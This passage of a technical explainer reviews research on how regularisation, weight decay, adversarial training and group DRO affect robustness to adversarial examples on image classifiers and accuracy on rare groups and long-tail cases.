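| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at all of them | 91.1% |
| Twelve networks averaged, attack aimed at one of them | 87.9% |
| Network that also models the images themselves | 97.5% |

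None of these helped much. Random noise is poor training because, under the linear model, its effects on the score nearly cancel out, so the network seldom sees a difficult input. By contrast, adversarial training of the same kind of network cut the error to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that dropout, pretraining and model averaging give no significant protection, but their evidence on individual regularisers is weaker than this suggests. Their maxout networks used dropout and were still easy to fool, but there is no matching result without dropout. The nearest test of pretraining is the last row of the table. L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its own training set, and smaller coefficients did not improve ordinary test error. The paper does not report how often an attack fooled those networks, so the result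 shows that L1 decay interfered with learning, but not that it failed to protect against adversarial examples.

Four years later, Goodfellow reached much the same conclusion in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Dropout did not seem to offer any robustness. Strong enough weight decay eventually did, but it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. He made a partial exception for label smoothing, logit squeezing and logit pairing, the only methods he knew of that gave some resistance without training directly against attacks. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities, and logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images.

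Such results can be misleading, according to the same lecture, because some defences only deprive the attacker of a useful gradient and leave the decision boundary where it was. This is called gradient masking. One can check for it by attacking the defended model with adversarial examples made on a different model, or with a search that needs no gradients. If these attacks succeed more often than the gradient attack, at least part of the apparent robustness was not real.

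### The case for weight decay

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that researchers had dismissed weight decay after one brief trial, and that it was better than adversarial training because it reduced errors of every kind. They went back to a linear classifier that tells threes from sevens. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of adversarial ones.

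Strong weight decay changes the direction of the weights in a linear classifier that separates images of threes from sevens. The training loss for an example with score s (positive when the answer is right) is log(1 + e^(−s)). When the weights are tiny, all scores are close to zero and the loss is nearly linear in s, at about log 2 − s/2. Every example then counts equally, and with similar numbers of both digits, the weights point along the difference between the average three and the average seven. With weak decay, examples that are already right by a wide margin hardly count, so the direction depends mostly on a few difficult images.

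Galloway and colleagues started from that difference between averages and trained with an L2 penalty. Errors under the fast gradient sign attack fell from 99% to 59%, while errors on ordinary images rose to about 4%. Adversarial training was clearly better on this attack, with about 29% errors under attack and 4% on ordinary images. An extremely strong L1 penalty reduced errors under attack to 25%, which fits the argument that L1 matches an attacker who can change every pixel a little.

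Galloway and colleagues base their case for weight decay on other attacks. They increased the size of the change from zero until accuracy fell to chance, and repeated this for attacks that can change only a few pixels but by any amount. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the adversarially trained model to guessing, while the model with weight decay lost accuracy gradually under both kinds of attack. Testing several kinds of attack is sensible, since a defence that works against only one may be of little use. However, they chose the pixels where the adversarially trained model's weights were most extreme, which tailored the attack to that model. A fair test would choose the worst pixels for each model separately.

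Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is harder to interpret. They compared a four-layer network that had weight decay with a much larger adversarially trained one by other researchers. With 26% of the pixel values randomly swapped, the small network was right 63.1% of the time and the large one 31.7%. This test measures accuracy on noisy images, because random swapping doesn't search for inputs that make a network fail. Under gradient attacks, the small network did better only when pixel values could change by more than 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas the usual benchmark allows 8. The networks also differed in design and size, and the training description suggests that the small one had adversarial training too.

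Two copies of the small network differed only in whether they were trained with weight decay. Weight decay usually added three to six percentage points of accuracy under small gradient attacks. Beyond a change of 16, the copy without it did better, although accuracy was only about 15% by then. So weight decay may help a little against small changes, but it is far from a substitute for adversarial training.

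To test whether weight decay helps a particular model, one can train it with several strengths of weight decay and plot ordinary error against the smallest input change that fools it. At least one of the attacks used to find that change should work without gradients. The versions compared should have the same ordinary error, because an inaccurate model can look hard to fool.

### Useful but fragile features

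Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. This is evidence against the idea that they come from overfitting, which regularisation would be expected to fix. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its particular training set, so models with different training sets should have different weaknesses.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. When they scaled the distortions up to 0.1 per pixel, between 22% and 50% of the examples made for a network from one half fooled a network from the other. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network and a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 84.6% of the adversarial examples that both got wrong. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, although it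 should have removed any weakness peculiar to one of them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the models share weaknesses because they have learned the same real patterns. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature without this property is non-robust. The sum of the 10,000 faint coordinates above is such a feature, since it predicts the label very well but a tiny change to each coordinate can reverse the prediction.

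To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered ordinary training images so that a standard model would classify each one as some other class, then labelled each image with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

A model trained on altered images, each relabelled with a randomly chosen class, got 63.3% of the normal CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it got 87.9%. Some of this accuracy could have come from visible features, which the alteration might have nudged slightly towards the new class. In a stricter version, every dog was relabelled as a cat, every cat as the same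 third class, and so on, so anything the model learned from visible features would lead it to the wrong answer. The model trained this way still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. It could only have done this by learning patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

They also tried the opposite, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Standard training on these images produced a model with good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

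Non-robust features explain why ordinary regularisation does so little to prevent adversarial examples. These features improve accuracy on held-out data, so a regulariser that removed them would lower average accuracy, and practitioners would reject it during tuning. A regulariser that keeps them leaves the model vulnerable. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either, because the same features predict the labels in the new data.

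Some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning failures specific to one set of weights, and treats them separately from examples that exploit non-robust features. Averaging several models or regularising them is more likely to help against bugs than against features that models share. A developer can roughly estimate the mix by retraining with another random seed and checking how many of the old adversarial examples the new model still misclassifies.

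Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. If so, they would be hard to remove without losing something the model needs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to models that learn from images without labels, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training. In both accounts, models still learn these features from standard training on labelled images.

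### The bias of gradient descent

Many networks can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to find certain kinds even without any explicit regulariser. This tendency, called implicit bias, often helps average accuracy, but *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that it can harm robustness.

Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It assumes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a standard classification loss. Earlier work had shown that once such a network classifies all the training examples correctly, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

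minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here θ is the list of all weights and constants, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, yᵢ is the label and N(xᵢ) is the network's output. Training, like an L2 penalty, favours small weights that still give every example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

Vardi and colleagues considered inputs of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Some network fits them and withstands any change up to a fixed fraction of √d. But if there are not too many examples and neither class is too small, every network that satisfies the conditions can be fooled by a change much shorter than √d. A single such change, added to examples of one class and subtracted from examples of the other, fools the network on every training example.

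A simple example shows how this happens. Let the input dimension d be 10,000, and suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each with the value 100 in a different coordinate and zero everywhere else. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. The network has one hidden unit for each input, whose output is added if that input's label is +1 and subtracted if it is −1.

In the robust version, each unit multiplies its own coordinate by 0.02 and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 on its own example. On any other example the result is −1, so the unit stays off, and no change to the input shorter than 50 can switch it on.

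In the fragile version, each unit multiplies its coordinate by 0.01 and subtracts nothing. It also outputs 1 on its own example, but its total on every other example is exactly zero, so any increase in its coordinate switches it on. An attacker can fool this network on an example labelled +1 by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class. Each of those units then outputs only 0.0004, but together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1. The change has a length of about 2.8, compared with 100 for the input. Both gradient descent's own bias and an L2 penalty favour the fragile network over the robust one because its weights and constants are smaller.

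For random inputs, the theorem applies only to training sets of about √d examples or fewer, far smaller than those used in practice. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random examples, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single small change still reversed the answers on at least 92% of the training examples, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise the individual examples.

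Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 to data with a pattern to learn. According to *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), they showed that if the data form clusters that are nearly unrelated to each other, gradient flow finds a network that does well on new data but that a small change to the input can fool, even though a much more robust network exists. The 2024 paper proves that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version leads gradient flow to a network that is both accurate and robust on this kind of data. The vulnerability therefore comes from the combination of data, network design and training method, and changing the design can remove it.

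Small starting weights and L2 penalties can also help, in a case that Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023). Suppose some pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight is a multiple of the pixel it acts on, so the weights on these pixels keep their random starting values. An attacker can then change the output by brightening the pixels. Smaller starting weights reduce this effect, and an L2 penalty shrinks the unused weights at every step, while fitting the training data keeps the useful ones from shrinking to zero. This changes the direction of the weights, as the linear model requires. But it protects only against kinds of change that never occur in the training data, so it doesn't protect against changes to non-robust features, which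 do occur there.

### Weight decay in current training

In large modern networks, weight decay often has a different effect from the one textbooks describe. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied both image classifiers trained for many passes over their data and language models trained for about one.

When image classifiers were trained for many passes over the data, weight decay did not stop them from fitting their training data perfectly, but it improved accuracy on new images only when combined with a large learning rate. Runs that ended with the same training loss and the same overall size of weights could still have different test errors, so small weights alone do not explain the gain. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that weight decay preserves some randomness in the training steps by keeping the loss from getting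 too close to zero, and that this randomness makes the networks' outputs less sensitive to changes in the *weights*.

Adversarial robustness depends on sensitivity to changes in the *input*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that weight decay can also roughly limit this sensitivity, but only with some training algorithms and network designs. Even then, in the linear model, lower sensitivity helps only if the scores do not shrink along with it.

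D'Angelo and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text. The model hardly overfitted even without weight decay, but weight decay still lowered its final *training* loss. A simplified training rule, in which each step uses only the sign of the gradient, shows why. Each step has the same length whatever the size of the weights, so it turns a short weight vector through a larger angle than a long one. Weight decay keeps the vector short, so it acts like a higher learning rate. This effective rate is proportional to the actual learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this by training without weight decay and adjusting the learning rate so that the ratio matched the run with weight decay throughout. The loss followed the same path in both runs.

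Recent results fit the view that the effect depends on the setting. When Opperman and colleagues compared regularisers in 2026, adding a penalty term to the loss improved accuracy on numerical datasets but not on images. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that very large values of weight decay work best when text is scarce, which suggests that weight decay limits overfitting when a language model makes many passes over the same data. All these studies measure loss or accuracy on ordinary data, so they give no reason to expect that a language model trained with the usual weight decay of 0.1 will be harder to attack.

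Removing weight decay can still make training unstable. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models with a learning rate of 0.001 in bfloat16, the low-precision number format that is standard for training large models. All three runs without weight decay broke down late in training and did not recover, while the runs with weight decay remained stable.

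## What regularisation does to rare groups and one-off cases

Unlike most adversarial examples, other rare inputs appear in the training data, but only a few times. Regularisers affect how much a model learns from them.

### A penalty on one rare case

Suppose a model predicts how many days parcels take to arrive. Its general rule works well, except that parcels to one island take a day longer. The model has a separate weight that adds w days for this island, so the right value of w is 1. If k of the n training examples went to the island, and training uses squared loss with a penalty L on w², the part of the objective that depends on w is

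(k/n)(1 − w)² + Lw².

The value that minimises it is

w = k/(k + nL).

With n = 1,000,000 and L = 0.0001, a single parcel to the island gives a w of about 0.01, so the model adds a quarter of an hour instead of a day. A hundred parcels give 0.5, and ten thousand give 0.99. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't raise w if L stays the same, because k and n grow together. The model adds half of the extra day when the island's share of the data equals L.

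Suppose instead that the single late parcel was a typing error, and parcels to the island take no longer than others. The formula still gives 0.01, which is close to the right answer. The penalty shrinks rare errors and rare correct exceptions by the same factor, because that factor depends only on how often the case occurs. Early stopping has a similar effect. If w starts at zero and gradient descent runs for a time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), then w = 1 − e^(−2kt/n). The rarest cases take longest to learn, so a short run mostly leaves them out.

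In a real network many cases share the same weights, so these numbers don't carry over, and learning a common rule can also undo an exception that the network has partly learned. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks on a sine curve with one stretch raised by 0.8. When 15% of the training points came from the raised stretch, the networks first raised their predictions there by about 0.65, then fell back to 0.43, and finally approached 0.8. Their error on the rest of the curve kept falling meanwhile. The rarer the exceptions, the deeper the dip: about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the data, and almost nothing at 40%. (Sabatelli calls the dip "overregularization", after children who say "went" and later "goed". The term has nothing to do with regularisers.)

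One of the study's four curves showed almost no dip, so rarity alone doesn't cause it. Sabatelli did not test early stopping, but a run that stopped during the dip would do well on the rule and badly on the exceptions.

### The long tail

Losing one-off cases matters because, as Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, in many datasets they add up to a substantial share of future inputs. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species in many poses and settings. A few of these combinations are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail.

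Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, each with one correct label, and assumes that a learner often can't predict a subpopulation's label before seeing an example from it. In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of them are so rare that ignoring them barely affects accuracy. Others have a frequency of around 1/n, and together these make up a noticeable part of future inputs. A learner can't tell from one example which kind it came from, so it has to fit both kinds to get the second kind right.

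Each one-off example that the learner gets wrong adds, on average, this much to its error rate:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a subpopulation. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

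Fitting a one-off example requires memorising its label. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model gets the example right after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. A regulariser that limits memorisation therefore raises the error rate on long-tailed data, and raises it more for small groups. In one calculation, capping memorisation at one half raises the error rate by 1.5 percentage points in a group with 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points in an otherwise identical group with 10,000. Feldman suggests balancing these increases by regularising some groups less than others.

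The argument even covers some mislabelled examples. The learner should fit an example that is the only one of its kind if its given label is more likely to be right than any other label. If the data contain many similar examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorisation may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

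Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on photographs. Using a random 70% of the training images for each model, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They scored each image's memorisation by how much more often models trained with it labelled it correctly than models trained without it. About 32% of the ImageNet images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training set cut test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of images chosen at random.

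They also looked for pairs of images in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs, involving about 3% of the test images. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in the pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%.

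The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so some of the benefit comes from how the data was collected. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar subjects from different sets of photographs. MNIST, where the images vary little and each digit has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs. Feldman and Zhang removed examples instead of varying a regulariser, so their experiment shows how much the memorised examples improve accuracy but not how many of them a given penalty would keep the model from memorising.

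### Classes that lose while the average gains

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different amounts of random cropping. This regulariser is a form of data augmentation that shows the network only part of each picture. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but cut accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. When they reused the network to recognise species in another dataset, cropping during the original training also cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

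Weight decay and dropout also helped some classes and hurt others. In a statistical test at the 95% confidence level, accuracy had not improved for 4.5% of the 1,000 classes with cropping and 30.3% with weight decay. Chance alone could produce up to 5% in so many tests, so the weight decay result is much stronger evidence than the cropping result.

Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so rarity doesn't explain these losses. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that cropping makes some classes overlap. A crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. They also found that in many of the apparent errors, the network had chosen another label that fitted the picture. When they accepted any reasonable label, the average loss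 for the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The loss for barn spiders disappeared, but 37 classes still lost more than 4 points.

Earlier researchers had tried cropping less in the classes that lost accuracy, but it did not work. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced cropping in the classes that the network predicted too often, such as "car" in the wheel example. This raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

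In language models, the effect of weight decay does depend on rarity. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They compared the usual average loss, in which common tokens dominate, with an average that counts every distinct token equally:

| Weight decay | Usual average loss | Loss with every distinct token counted equally |
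|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At a weight decay of 1, the second loss is about two and a half times as high as with no weight decay, and the usual loss is a third higher. At 0.1, the common setting for large models, both effects are small. Both losses were measured on the training data, so they don't measure how well the models would predict rare tokens in new text. The models were also trained on the same small dataset many times over, which developers of large language models mostly avoid.

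Pruning, which sets many of a network's weights to zero, can also hurt some classes much more than others. It is mainly used to reduce the computing resources a network needs, but Opperman and colleagues also class it as a regulariser. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes differed significantly from the average change. About 50 would be expected by chance. Among the affected classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

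The images on which pruning changed the usual answer were already difficult for the unpruned networks, which got only about 40% of them right. People who inspected a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of others. As with cropping, some of the measured harm therefore comes from bad labels. Storing the weights at lower precision did less harm than removing them. The most aggressive version kept accuracy at 76.5% and significantly affected 119 classes.

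### Spurious correlations and group DRO

Rare groups are especially at risk when a model can rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with the label in most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. *SAGE* (2026) lists the dataset's training groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that classifies by background alone gets 95% of these images right but gets every image in the two small groups wrong.

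Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often go with contradiction, and the smallest group consists of sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence.

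Instead of the average loss over all examples, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses and scales the model's updates by these weights. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

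The table gives accuracy on test data, first the average and then the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
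| CelebA, standard | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

The strong penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. With ordinary training, they lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it fell by three points while average accuracy rose by one. With group DRO, the same penalties greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

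On all three datasets, the run with the highest worst-group accuracy had the lowest average accuracy. Anyone who chose settings by average accuracy, as people usually do, would have rejected that run. A developer who cares about a rare group should therefore choose the strength of regularisation by accuracy on that group.

### Why reweighting needs a regulariser

Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA with standard regularisation, even though it puts more weight on the worst group. The parcel example shows why. If every island parcel counts v times, the best weight becomes

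w = vk/(vk + nL).

Without a penalty, L is zero, so the model fits the island perfectly (w = 1) whatever the weight v. With the earlier penalty, counting a single parcel a hundred times raises w from 0.01 to 0.5. v also matters under early stopping, because the exponent in the early-stopping formula becomes −2vkt/n. If training runs long enough, w approaches 1 for any v.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded, and after 1,000 passes over the data the share of test images classified as dogs no longer depended on the weights. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout did not.

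The implicit bias of gradient descent may explain this. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, further training keeps enlarging its weights, and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Its final position depends on where those examples lie, not on how heavily the loss weights each one. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) showed that in this linear case the importance weights change how fast training reaches that position. An L2 penalty stops the classifier's weights from growing indefinitely, but dropout does not penalise large weights.

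Byrd and Lipton point out that this makes reweighting hard to tune, because its effect depends on the strength of the penalty. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that an L2 penalty restored some of reweighting's effect on CIFAR-10, but not when one class had far fewer examples than the other.

A model can classify every training example of a rare group correctly without having learned what those examples have in common. In Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs on Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on every training group but only 60% on the worst group's test images. A strong penalty narrows this gap but prevents the model from fitting every training example, and which ones it gets wrong depends on the training objective. Under a strong penalty, accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7%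 with ordinary training but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, sampling equally often from every group. This fixes each group's share in advance, whereas group DRO adjusts the shares during training according to each group's loss. With the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. A stronger L2 penalty did not help ordinary training or group DRO on MultiNLI, so the gain there required early stopping.

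Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. One correction adds C/√(group size) to each group's loss, where C is a constant the developer tunes, so that training focuses more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must first suspect a particular shortcut and then label the data for it. Later methods require less labelling, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them by the labels they use. Several need group labels only for a validation set, the held-out data on which developers choose settings. One of these, JTT, trains a model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Another, DFR, keeps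 the trained network and refits only its last layer. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) notes that methods that refit the last layer often use held-out data with equal numbers from each group. A few methods, such as GEORGE, infer the groups.

As the parcel example shows, the first model also gets mislabelled examples wrong, so putting extra weight on its errors may teach the second model the labelling mistakes. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) proposes a way of choosing weights that is meant to deal with both problems.

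Methods that train without group labels may still need them for choosing settings, as *ProME* (2026) does. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes a method for tabular data that needs group labels for neither step. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes a penalty designed to help the worst-performing group. It penalises a network's reliance on misleading cues in its internal representation, which ordinary weight decay does not do.

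Ordinary training has hardly improved on these benchmarks since 2019. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested methods for predicting people's incomes when the mix of education levels differed between training and test data. Compared with ordinary training, a new version of group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 61% and average accuracy from 55% to about 72%.

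Group labels still make a large difference. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) compared methods on image datasets with deliberately uneven groups and found that simple methods using group labels were competitive with group DRO. When the data contained many groups, none of the methods without group labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any of the eight datasets tested.

Small differences between the better methods may mean little, because the rare groups are also small in the test data. According to *SAGE*, CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men. An accuracy of about 89% on that group has a standard error of more than two percentage points.

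## Training on the failing inputs

A developer who knows which inputs a model gets wrong can add them to the training data with the right answers. Adversarial training repeats this, searching again for failures after each round. Its success depends on which inputs the search covers, how reliably it finds failures, and whether anyone knows the right answers.

### The min-max method

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. The developer first chooses a set S of allowed perturbations, meaning the changes δ that an attacker may make to an input. Training then tries to solve

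minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ is the list of weights and L is the loss on the altered input x + δ with its original label y. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner maximum.

For images, S usually lets every pixel change by up to some limit ε. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 photographs is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each training step then has two parts:

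1. The inner search looks for the worst allowed change by projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the limits and repeatedly moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss. After each move, it puts any pixel that has left its allowed range back at the nearest allowed value. With steps of size 2, a pixel whose true value is 100 might start at 103 and go to 105, 107 and then 108, where it has to stop.
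2. The outer update is an ordinary training step on the altered image, as if that image had been in the dataset all along.

Danskin's theorem justifies the outer update if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway.

The search for failing inputs has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and allowed large changes, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against PGD. They also checked PGD by starting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though an isolated input with a much higher loss could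 still exist.

Their MNIST network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Larger networks did better. Very small ones trained against PGD gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. This fits Christiano's guess that classifying every small perturbation correctly takes a larger network.

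The objective covers the worst case over δ but only the average over x. A network can therefore have a low robust error (its error rate on attacked inputs) and still fail throughout a rare region of x, because that region adds little to the average. The objective also does not cover changes outside S. On MNIST, where training allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped sharply when attackers could go slightly beyond that limit. S cannot always be made larger, because the original label must stay correct. If every pixel may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into a plain grey square.

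### What success looks like

No program can check whether an altered picture of a bird still looks like a bird, so people have to judge whether an attack has exposed a mistake. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* therefore proposes that a classifier is robust if any change that alters its answer would also alter a person's. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network partly meets this standard. When an attacker had enough freedom to fool it, many of the changes made sense to a person, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7, though some meaningless speckles remained.

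Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the idea on people. They designed small changes to photographs of animals, using separately several image networks of the same design, some trained ordinarily and some adversarially. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Adversarial training had limited this size to 1, 3 or 10, and the test used sizes up to 30. For comparison, two different photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories.

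Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed using the ordinary network hardly affected people. But when they used the network trained at size 3 to design changes of size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

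Adversarial training had therefore removed many of the meaningless weaknesses and left the network sensitive to changes that people also respond to. However, people typically needed changes about twice as large as the network did, so some pictures with changes between those two sizes still fool the network but not people.

### Robust overfitting

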